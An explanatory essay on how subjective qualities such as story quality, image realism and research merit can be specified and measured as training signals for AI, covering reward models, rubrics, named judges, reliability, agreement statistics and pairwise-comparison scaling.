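# Specifying and measuring subjective qualities for AI alignment

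## What is a subjective quality, and why must AI training measure it?

A subjective quality is one that people have to judge because there is no independent answer to check against, such as how realistic an image looks or how well a story reads. Developers care about these qualities because users do. They often improve an AI system by scoring its outputs and training it towards higher scores. If the score for good writing is wrong, training will improve something other than the writing. Measuring subjective qualities is therefore part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

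Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts customer records by date. A programmer can write tests beforehand and check whether the program passes, and a colleague who doubts the result can rerun them. Now suppose the person asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, and the system writes two. One careful reader prefers the quieter story. Another, equally careful, finds it dull and prefers the one with the shipwreck. Rereading might change either reader's mind, but neither has anything like those tests to check their judgment against.

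The tests provide ground truth, meaning an answer that people accept as correct and can check a judgment against. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, calls this kind of training signal a verifiable reward because a program decides it, without a human or a second neural network. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) illustrate a similar divide with wine. If Sam says a wine comes from Oregon and Alex says it does not, one of them is wrong. If Sam calls it tasty and Alex disagrees, it seems that both can be right, which philosophers call faultless disagreement. Philosophers dispute whether such disagreements exist. Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* sets out a simple argument that they are impossible, then defends a relativism that rejects one of its premises. Developers can train a system without settling this debate, since on either view nobody can look up which lighthouse story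 is better.

Some judgments of a subjective quality can still be better than others. The blogger andreiski, in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, notes that critics have changed the literary canon by arguing about what literature is for, and that even in mathematics somebody has to decide which theorems are worth proving. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Few people could write down a rule for telling whether a picture contains a bus, yet almost anyone can tell. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

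Subjective qualities differ in how hard they are to judge. Image realism is the degree to which a generated picture looks like a photograph of something real, and most people can give an opinion on it in seconds. Writing quality takes longer to judge and depends more on who is reading. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which presents a reward system for storytelling, notes that older automatic measures count the word sequences a text shares with a reference text, and so miss coherence and originality. Few people are qualified to judge scientific merit, the soundness and worth of a piece of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had to use the opinions of experienced researchers as the answer key for its test, in which AI models choose between two AI safety research proposals and are scored on their agreement with those researchers.

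Scientific merit also bears most directly on alignment. A leading proposal is to hand a growing share of safety research to AI systems, and someone will have to judge whether that research is good. Later events sometimes correct a bad judgment. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. They argue that safety research cannot count on such a correction, because a system wrongly judged safe could be deployed before anyone finds the mistake.

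### How a judgment becomes a training signal

A developer could try to avoid measuring quality by training the system to copy good stories. Training by imitation adjusts a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in example texts. It needs no score, though somebody still has to choose the examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that this teaches the model to reproduce features of texts it has seen. It does not teach the model which of two whole responses is better, or which kind to avoid. Reinforcement learning can teach both. The model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Every attempt therefore needs a score. Tests provide it for the sorting program, but people have to provide it for the lighthouse story, directly or indirectly.

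Lambert describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's instructions. They then collect people's preferences, typically by showing them two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. Developers use many of these pairwise comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that people preferred tend to get higher numbers. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. This cycle repeats many times without people, so the reward model scores responses that no human has read, based on patterns in the responses that people compared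 earlier.

Some developers instead use a model judge, an existing language or vision-language model that they prompt to rate or compare outputs. They often give it a rubric, a written list of criteria, sometimes with points for each. Some systems combine these approaches. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a creative-writing system called Writing-Zero, whose reward model compares two pieces using explicit writing principles, and another system, ACE-RL, that draws up new criteria for each instruction. These designs still need human judgment, both as a source of the principles and as the obvious check on a model judge's verdicts.

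Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what good solutions are, each solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it ranks solutions by degree. Wei calls this connection a law, though it reads more like a rule of thumb. Human readers are slow and expensive, while a reward model is fast, scores many stories at once and returns a graded number. But a reward model doesn't make people agree on which stories are good, and it inherits the limits of the people whose judgments it learns from. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which trains a reward to recognise expert writing, states that the preferences of non-expert annotators cannot certify that a text reaches expert quality.

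The reward is therefore what Lambert calls "at best a proxy objective", a measurable score that training optimises in place of the quality itself. A story's score depends on its quality, but also on which readers a company hired, what it asked them, how much time they had, and how imperfectly the reward model imitates their choices. If training optimises the score hard enough, the score can keep rising after the writing has stopped improving, which researchers call over-optimisation.

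### Random error and bias

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) compares measuring AI systems to psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits such as intelligence, because researchers in both fields have to infer what they want to know from indirect signs. Psychometricians have long experience with fallible scores, and their vocabulary also applies to measuring AI.

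A woman who weighs exactly 70 kilos steps on an old scale five times and reads 69.4, 70.8, 70.1, 69.3 and 70.4. Her neighbour's scale shows 72.0 every time. The old scale has random error, which scatters its readings on both sides of a central value. These five happen to average 70.0. The neighbour's scale has a bias, a systematic error that pushes every reading the same way. Averaging its readings gives 72.0, however many she takes. Precision means how small the random error is, so the neighbour's scale is more precise, even though its readings are wrong. A scale can have both faults, like the rusty one in Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, which is erratic and also reads three pounds heavy.

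The average that endless repeats would give is called the true score, which is a misleading name. On the neighbour's scale, the woman's true score is 72. Individual Psychometrics' *Reliability* calls the term "something of a misnomer" because any flaw in the instrument passes into the true score. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, likewise set aside what they call the platonic interpretation, in which the true score is exactly what the test is meant to measure. In the basic equation of classical test theory, an observed score equals the true score plus random error, so a constant bias is hidden in the true score.

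For a story, a repeat means a fresh judge. The story's true score is the average rating it would get from endlessly many judges of a given kind under the same procedure. Lee and Harris stress that no definition of a repeat is universally correct and that the investigator has to choose one. This choice affects the true score. For example, a critic may dislike all stories about the sea. If each repeat draws a new critic at random, that dislike is random error and averages out over many critics. If the repeats are the same critic on different days, the dislike affects every rating and becomes part of the true score.

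Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. It ranges from 0, when the variation is all random error, to 1, when there is no random error. It depends on the items as well as the instrument. A scale that is randomly off by half a kilo or so has a reliability close to 1 for a crowd of adults, because their weights differ by tens of kilos. If the same scale weighed newborn kittens, the variation in its readings would be nearly all error, even though the scale is just as precise. Human judges' scores may likewise become less reliable as AI systems improve, because readers who easily separate a good story from a bad one may struggle to separate two good ones. High reliability also doesn't rule out bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, which is reliable but inaccurate.

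Validity is whether a score measures the quality that its users say it measures. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) starts with this question. Lee and Harris note that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability. A score can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. For example, a bathroom scale may measure weight perfectly, but weight is a poor measure of fitness. *Measurement to Meaning*, which proposes a framework for judging claims about AI systems, gives the example of a high mathematics score that might reflect broad reasoning ability or only skill at mathematics tests. Similarly, if raters tend to prefer longer stories, their ratings may be partly a dependable measure of length.

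Random error is easier to find than systematic error. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error relative to the average of infinitely many repeated measurements, so an investigator can estimate it by repeating the measurement. It defines systematic error relative to a true value, a measurement standard or a conventional value. The woman can discover her neighbour's extra two kilos with a certified weight, but there is no comparable standard for judging short stories.

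Some biases can be detected without an answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab describes position bias, a model judge's tendency to favour whichever response comes first. If an investigator swaps the order, a judge with this bias contradicts its earlier verdict. This check would not reveal a preference for long stories. To call that preference a bias, an investigator has to say whose judgment, or which description of good writing, serves as the reference, and a reader who enjoys long stories may object.

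Scatter and bias also affect training differently. Scatter in the judgments has no consistent pattern, so with enough comparisons a reward model can mostly average it out. A bias is a pattern, so the reward model learns it along with everything else the judges have in common, and more comparisons from the same judges only reinforce it. The supply of comparisons is always limited, though, and any scatter that isn't averaged out becomes a fixed error in the finished reward model, which then makes the same mistake about the same story each time. Even with an unbiased score, choosing the top-scoring output partly selects for luck, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* points out.

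Anyone who trains a system towards a subjective quality therefore needs to find out exactly what the score measures, including whose judgment it records, and how much error training can tolerate. The tolerable amount may well differ between random error and bias. A developer can reduce random error by paying for more judgments, but more judgments from the same kind of reader will not remove a bias that those readers share.

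## How can a subjective quality be specified?

Before developers can score how realistic a picture looks, they have to decide what they mean by realistic. People use the word for a picture that could pass for a photograph, for one with no visible mistakes, and for a painting of something that could exist. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend borrowing a method that social scientists use for contested concepts such as democracy. They adapt its four levels from work by Adcock and Collier.

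### From a vague concept to a score

The background concept is everything that people mean by a word. Researchers narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that includes observable signs of the quality they want to measure. This definition is a specification, which states what counts as having the quality and to what degree. Researchers then operationalise the definition by turning it into a concrete procedure, with judges, questions, a scale and a rule for combining the answers. They apply the procedure to particular outputs to get individual scores.

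Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as an example. They first choose some groups, such as women and people over 40. They then look in existing research for linguistic patterns that mark demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text in an output as the number of times these patterns occur. They consider who should do the counting only after they have defined what to count. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training.

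Suppose a colleague points out that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs. Training the counters better would not help, because the definition is at fault. If the counters instead keep missing comparisons with animals, the definition can stay as it is, but the instructions need work. Keeping the definition separate from the instructions also lets people who know nothing about machine learning object to it. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) gives an earlier version of the argument, objecting that machine learning researchers appear to jump straight from the vague concept to the measuring instrument. When that happens, the wording of the questionnaire becomes the definition, even if nobody intended it.

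*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi et al., 2023) shows how much the wording can matter, though the image generators it studied are now long out of date. Crowdworkers rated 200 pairs of a caption and an image. Half of the images were real photographs, and Stable Diffusion generated the other half. One questionnaire asked about the image's general quality and used ordinary five-point labels. The other asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real. It also used more exact wording to ask how well the image matched its caption, which researchers call alignment (in a narrower sense than AI alignment).

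Otani and colleagues measured agreement between the workers with Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the more specific questionnaire, alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for the match with the caption, though these figures are still low. The realism question also changed in meaning, from "Is this a good image?" to "Does this look real?", so part of that gain probably came from the researchers choosing one meaning where the workers had previously chosen their own.

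There are at least five ways to specify a subjective quality. We can compare them by asking which of two hypothetical pictures of a dog on a beach, both made by an image generator, looks more real. One picture is sharp and glossy, like a travel advertisement, and has nothing physically wrong with it. The other is dim and slightly blurred, like a phone snapshot, but the dog's shadow falls towards the sun.

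### Written criteria

A rubric for realism might give one point each for correct anatomy, consistent shadows and fine detail. The advertisement gets all three points and the snapshot gets one. The rubric specifies what counts and how much, and the points for each criterion show why a picture got its score. But this rubric has no criterion for glossiness, so the advertisement loses no points for the gloss that makes it look artificial.

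Even a careful rubric leaves some cases open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners (2026)* looked at essays from the Thai bar exam, where the marking rules give a correct answer 0 or 1 if its reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good. The rules don't cover a correct answer that omits a decisive citation. Three examiners gave one such answer 1, 7 and 8, and three language models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All six identified the omission but differed on which category it put the answer in.

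Vague words in a rubric can hide disagreement. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* that everyone who shares a language praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but that critics mean different things by these words when they discuss particular works. Everyone may therefore approve of a rubric that awards points for elegance, yet graders may still score the same work differently.

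People who write rubrics also tend to discover their criteria only after they start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes users who had to state criteria to grade a model's outputs, but had to grade some outputs before they knew what their criteria were. Their criteria changed as they graded, which the study calls criteria drift. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tries to recover experts' criteria from their inline comments. Its procedure adds a criterion when a recurring concern still doesn't fit any existing one after those have been revised.

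AI has made rubrics easy to produce, which makes it harder to choose between them. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, point out that an economist can ask a model for many plausible rubrics for "economic policy uncertainty", each slightly different in what it counts. The economist's conclusions may then depend on which rubric they use. Dell and Rambachan think the economist can choose between the rubrics only by drawing on theory and knowledge of the setting.

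### Criteria that experts cannot state

Experts may judge partly by tacit criteria, which they use but can't fully put into words. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an expert's stated criteria help a model score as that expert would. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored AI-generated business proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity and innovativeness, then filled in a questionnaire about their background and how they assign scores. The researchers adjusted a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, towards each expert with a few examples, sometimes including the expert's stated criteria and sometimes only their background. They then counted how often the model's score exactly matched the expert's, using 438 test proposals in all.

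Adding the criteria raised accuracy for one expert, made no difference for another and lowered it for the other seven, in the worst case from 31.67% to 18.33%. One explanation is that the experts did not score by the criteria they wrote down. Lin and colleagues note that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so their answers may be rationalisations. They also tested only one small model and one method of editing it, and a stronger model might make better use of the same criteria.

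The experts' judgments also shifted over time. When they re-scored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. Since the scores moved in both directions, some of the changes may be random variation rather than changed standards.

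Rubrics can still be useful, but these problems suggest treating an expert's account of good work as a hypothesis about how that expert judges. Before relying on a rubric based on that account, a developer should check whether it predicts the expert's scores, preferably from more than one occasion.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimate how much written criteria miss when researchers collect as many of them as they can. They assembled 2.8 million texts with records of how people had received them, such as votes, acceptances and prizes, and set 42 prediction tasks. For each task, they used several automated methods to find criteria that predicted people's choices. They then trained one model to predict those choices from the texts' scores on the criteria, and a second from both the scores and the texts themselves.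 They estimate what the criteria leave out by how much better the second model predicts the choices.

The measure of success is the chance that a model ranks a preferred text above one that people did not prefer, so guessing gives 0.5. For stories on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the criteria alone reached 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792, so the criteria captured 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 61% for acceptance of academic papers and about 85% or more in code, mathematics, journalism and law, though some tasks in those fields fell below that. The audience matters as well as the field, since the criteria did as well as the full model on expert-chosen "best of" lists of fiction.

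A model that reads the whole text can also use clues unrelated to quality. When Spangher and colleagues corrected for such clues on the r/WritingPrompts task, the full model's result fell from 0.79 towards 0.73, still above 0.668, their estimate of the best that written criteria could do. They claim that several other explanations don't account for the difference, but not that they have shown it to be tacit knowledge.

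### Closeness to a reference set

A developer who can't describe a quality can specify it with examples. For realism, they can collect real photographs and compute how far a generated picture is from them. They don't have to say what makes a photograph look real, but they do have to choose the photographs and the distance measure. The advertisement would probably be closer to a collection of professional travel photography, and the snapshot closer to a collection of phone pictures. The misplaced shadow might not affect either result if the distance measure doesn't register where the sun is.

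Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a widely used measure of this kind, compares a whole batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. Otani and colleagues compared it with people's ratings for four early generators, using their more specific questionnaire:

| Generator | People's realism rating (1 to 5) | FID (lower means closer to real photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 32.19 |
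| GLIDE | 2.56 | 39.80 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 |

Human raters ranked GLIDE second and CogView2 third, but by FID, GLIDE came last and CogView2 first. Otani and colleagues noticed that CogView2's images had more irregular textures than Stable Diffusion's, a difference that FID didn't capture. They also cite earlier work in which resizing and compressing images changed their FID considerably but barely affected how good they looked.

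A further problem is that excellent writing or research may be unlike anything in the collection. A story that resembles a thousand admired stories may be competent but stale.

### The verdict of named judges

A specification can also name the people whose judgment decides whether something has the quality. Hume proposed this for art. He held that beauty exists only in the mind of the person contemplating a work, but he also thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. His standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of true judges, people of good sense and delicate taste who have practised judging art, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice.

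Hume used "delicacy" to mean the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture. He illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

Critics of Hume object that his standard is circular. If good art is whatever good judges approve, and people recognise good judges by their approval of good art, then neither can be identified first. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, discusses Peter Kivy's reply that most of the five marks of a good judge, including good sense and freedom from prejudice, can be recognised without first deciding which art is good. Windsor thinks this doesn't work for delicacy, and relies on the test of time instead. Homer's poems have pleased readers in many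 countries for two thousand years, so their merit does not depend on any panel's verdict. Critics can derive general rules from works like these. Someone then shows delicacy by noticing merits and flaws that fall under the rules but that others miss.

That reply breaks the circle if lasting fame is a good guide to merit, which is debatable. Windsor mentions that the painter Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. There is also a regress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains, somebody has to decide whether a critic's responses are delicate enough and whether the critic has made the right comparisons, and these are further questions of value.

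A research proposal that a model has just written has not had time to pass any test, so developers usually have to pick judges by their credentials. The TASTE benchmark, for example, used experienced researchers. For pictures, records can show whether a camera took an image, so developers could instead hire people shown to be good at telling photographs from generated pictures. Those judges would probably notice the snapshot's impossible shadow and prefer the advertisement, but they might be a poor guide to how real a picture looks to everyone else.

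The choice of judges can change the scores a great deal. Otani and colleagues gave their more specific questionnaire to several groups of crowdworkers. A group screened only for age and track record rated Stable Diffusion's images 3.81 out of 5 for realism, against 4.78 for real photographs. Workers the platform had certified as strong performers gave 2.65 and 4.58, a gap about twice as wide. Specifying the judges also does not guarantee a single verdict. Hume allowed that a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard could decide between these preferences.

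### Comparison without stated criteria

In a pairwise comparison, the specification can be as short as "choose the one that looks more real". This fixes the pictures and the form of the answer but leaves the criteria to each judge, who can use criteria they couldn't put into words. Many casual viewers would probably choose the snapshot, because it looks like the pictures on their own phones and they wouldn't check the shadow.

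Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pairwise choices with rubrics for judging legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by asking it for excellent, good or intermediate analysis, precision and other qualities. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the answers, using expert-written rubrics for some tasks and pairwise choices for others. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put the higher-level answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50% with either method. A typical comparison took 1.92 minutes, and a typical rubric score took 4.73 minutes.

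The better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, then ran 300 more comparisons. Under a simplifying assumption, they attribute about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the higher-level answers to length. Longer legal work may be better, since it can cover more unusual cases, but the lawyers may also have used length as a shortcut for judging quality. We can't tell which from their choices alone. The rubrics often failed to distinguish answers from different levels, which got the same number of points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria.

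Comparisons also don't measure how good something is in absolute terms. If both pictures of the dog were dreadful, one would still win. Otani and colleagues chose ratings over comparisons partly for this reason.

### What people do, and what happens later

A researcher can also record what people do instead of asking their opinions about quality. For realism, viewers could look at generated pictures mixed with real photographs and say which are which. A picture's score would be the share of viewers who take it for a photograph. There is ground truth about where each picture came from, but there is no correct viewing time. After one second, the snapshot would probably fool more viewers than the advertisement. After a minute, enough viewers might have noticed the snapshot's shadow for the advertisement to score higher. The score also depends on who the viewers are and how suspicious the instructions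 make them.

For writing and research, the equivalent is the response a work gets, such as the votes, acceptances and prizes that Spangher and colleagues used. These records reflect real decisions, and newcomers to a field learn its standards partly by watching which work succeeds. But success also has other causes. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are against the client. Different kinds of success also depend on different qualities. In academic research, Spangher and colleagues found that the criteria that predicted citations only weakly matched those that predicted prizes, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

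An outcome may even have little to do with the quality that seems most important. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answers were accepted, scoring at most 0.55 where guessing gives 0.5. Written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, scored 0.65 to 0.66. The people asking may have wanted clarity above all, or programs may be bad at checking informal mathematics.

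Many outcomes also arrive too late to use directly. Citations take years to accumulate, so a developer who wants to reward a model for a paper it has just written would have to predict them, and the prediction would add its own errors.

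## How do human judgments become a score with a known error?

Suppose twelve readers rate the story about the lighthouse keeper from 1 to 5, and their ratings average 3.6. Before a company trains a system on that average, it should estimate how different the average might have been with twelve other readers. It can do this from how much the readers' ratings vary, without knowing how good the story is.

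### Averaging ratings

The estimate starts from the basic equation of classical test theory, rating = true score + error. Since the true score is the average that endlessly many judges would give, the errors average out to zero by definition. The formulas below also assume that one judge's error tells us nothing about another's. (Whether a story has a single true score when readers' tastes differ is a separate dispute.)

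Engineers who test phone and video quality call the average rating a mean opinion score. Its standard error is roughly how far the average typically falls from the true score. It equals the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of the number of judges. If the twelve ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2 / √12, or about 0.35, and the story's true score is probably between 2.9 and 4.3. The company would need 48 judges to halve the error.

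An error of 0.35 is small if stories differ by whole points and large if they differ by tenths. Reliability takes this into account. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of the ratings (the square of their standard deviation) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, so:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

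Here the error variance of a single rating is 1.2², or 1.44. Suppose the stories' true scores have a variance of 0.48. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.48 / 1.92, which is 0.25. Averaging four ratings divides the error variance by four and leaves the true scores alone, so reliability rises to 0.48 / 0.84, or 0.57. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly from the reliability r of one rating:

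reliability of the average of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Judges per story | Reliability of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 57 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

The first few extra judges help a lot, and later ones help much less. If a publication reports only the reliability of its scores, readers can calculate the standard error by multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by √(1 − reliability). In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, so the standard error is about 1.6 points. Two AI systems a point or two apart could easily swap places if someone repeated the test.

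Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that thirteen people had rated for similarity of meaning. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of thirteen had 0.95. Given only two ratings per word pair, the formula also closely predicted how well the averages from two new rounds of crowdworker ratings would agree, even with thirteen ratings per pair in each round. Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers often use averages but publish only the reliability of single ratings, which makes their data look less reliable than it is. Averaging also made a large difference in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), where eight people's ratings of image captions had a correlation of only 0.65 with each other, but their average had a correlation of 0.93 with the reference scores.

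High reliability means that another panel of the same kind would give similar scores, but a different kind of panel might not. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, had new crowdworkers rate the WordSim word pairs many years after the original study. The average rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19 on the ten-point scale. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, had died in the meantime, and the new workers probably associated his name with different things.

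### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often publish how often their judges agree, but the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two people sort 100 pictures into "looks real" and "looks fake", and each calls 90 of them real. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on about 82 pictures, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement on 85 pictures would be only slightly better than chance.

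Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the pictures, it is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing ratings, which is useful because few crowdworkers rate every item. It can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, whereas plain kappa treats them as equal.

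The intraclass correlation estimates the reliability of numerical ratings. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes its several versions, which differ in whether they apply to one rating or an average, and in how they treat harsh judges. Suppose one judge gives three stories 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The judges rank the stories identically, so a version that measures only consistency gives 1, while one that also requires the scores to match gives 0.33. If both judges rate every story, the consistency version may be enough, since harshness doesn't affect the ranking. If each story goes to a different judge, some stories will get low scores only because their judge was harsh, so the version that requires matching scores is the right choice.

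Correcting for chance can make agreement look low when nearly all items belong in one category. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted test items into two categories. For one language, all three agreed on 84% of the items, and pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time on average. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.25, and its uncertainty range included zero. These figures imply that over nine-tenths of the labels were in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was about 85%. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.88.

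Both coefficients are correct. The annotators' labels were mostly consistent, but the rare category had too few items to show whether the annotators could recognise them. A reader needs the raw agreement and the share of items in each category to see this. James notes that researchers commonly describe ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but don't all accept the same thresholds.

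In pairwise comparisons, if the investigator shuffles which story comes first, two judges who guess will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and equals twice the agreement rate minus 1, so an agreement rate of 68% gives a kappa of 0.36.

### Turning choices into a scale

A pile of choices between stories isn't yet a score. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to get one in 1927. Each story has a true quality, but a reader's impression of it varies randomly around that quality, following a normal distribution (the bell curve). The reader chooses whichever story makes the better impression. A much better story nearly always wins, and a slightly better one wins a little more than half the time. In symbols, if the stories have qualities qA and qB, and their impressions have standard deviations σA and σB:

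probability that A wins = Φ((qA − qB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. In Case V, the most common version, the standard deviation is the same for every item. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) explains that this standard deviation covers both changes in a single observer's impressions and differences between observers. A reader's consistent dislike of sea stories therefore counts as noise.

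The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a similar one that is easier to calculate. If the stories have scores sA and sB:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB))

In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply. Suppose readers prefer A to B three times out of four, which is odds of 3 to 1, and prefer B to C equally often. The model then predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, so A should win 90% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 91%. The choice between the two models rarely matters much for ordinary data.

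To fit either model, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Readers don't have to compare every pair, but a chain of comparisons has to connect all the items. If readers only compare sea stories with each other and ghost stories with each other, no amount of data will show whether the sea stories are better than the ghost stories. The data also determine only the differences between scores, since adding 10 to every score doesn't change any predictions (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

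Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula, so rewards have no natural zero either. A reward of 2 means only that readers would probably prefer the story to one with a reward of 1 for the same prompt, not that the story is good.

### Ratings or comparisons?

A rating seems to carry more information than a choice, because two ratings show which item scored higher and by how much, while a choice shows only which item won. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this reasoning in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into choices and compared the errors.

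In all seven tasks, choosing directly between two options was faster and gave fewer errors than estimating a number for each. When people judged which of two pairs of cities was further apart, 17% of direct choices were wrong, compared with 46% of those derived from numerical estimates. For the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. People evidently don't compare things by first putting a number on each.

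The advantage was smaller for the two tasks without a right answer, where Shah and colleagues counted disagreements between people instead of errors. Disagreement was 29% against 31% for advertising taglines, and 22% against 27% for the relevance of search results. Their mathematical analysis found that the squared error falls in proportion to the number of answers with either method, so which method is better depends on how noisy the answers are, however many are collected. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing, but developers have no such items for a subjective quality. Developers could instead compare how well each method's results repeat, although this would not detect a shared bias.

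*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant comparison. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, both rated and compared the same 150 Chinese paintings on five dimensions, including brush technique and composition. Kendall's W, which is 1 when judges rank everything identically, was 0.795 for rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings from ratings. The gap tended to be larger for the more subjective dimensions, such as artistic conception.

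The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, and this difference in number would favour comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still gave a better ranking when they equalised the number of judgments. However, the full design requires twelve times as many comparisons as ratings to get that better ranking.

The ratings were still useful because comparisons gave no common scale for the three categories of painting. Zhao and colleagues fixed the 1-to-5 scale using paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on, and used comparisons to order the rest. They estimated the final scores with two methods, whose results differed by 0.157 on average with the fixed points and by 0.282 without them. A developer who has to decide whether any story is good enough to publish therefore needs ratings, or some other fixed point, as well as comparisons.

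### Choices that go in circles

Sometimes a reader prefers story A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle can arise from noise alone. If the three stories are equally good and the reader is effectively guessing, the chance of a cycle is one in four. Even in the earlier example, where A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, about 11% of readers would produce a cycle.

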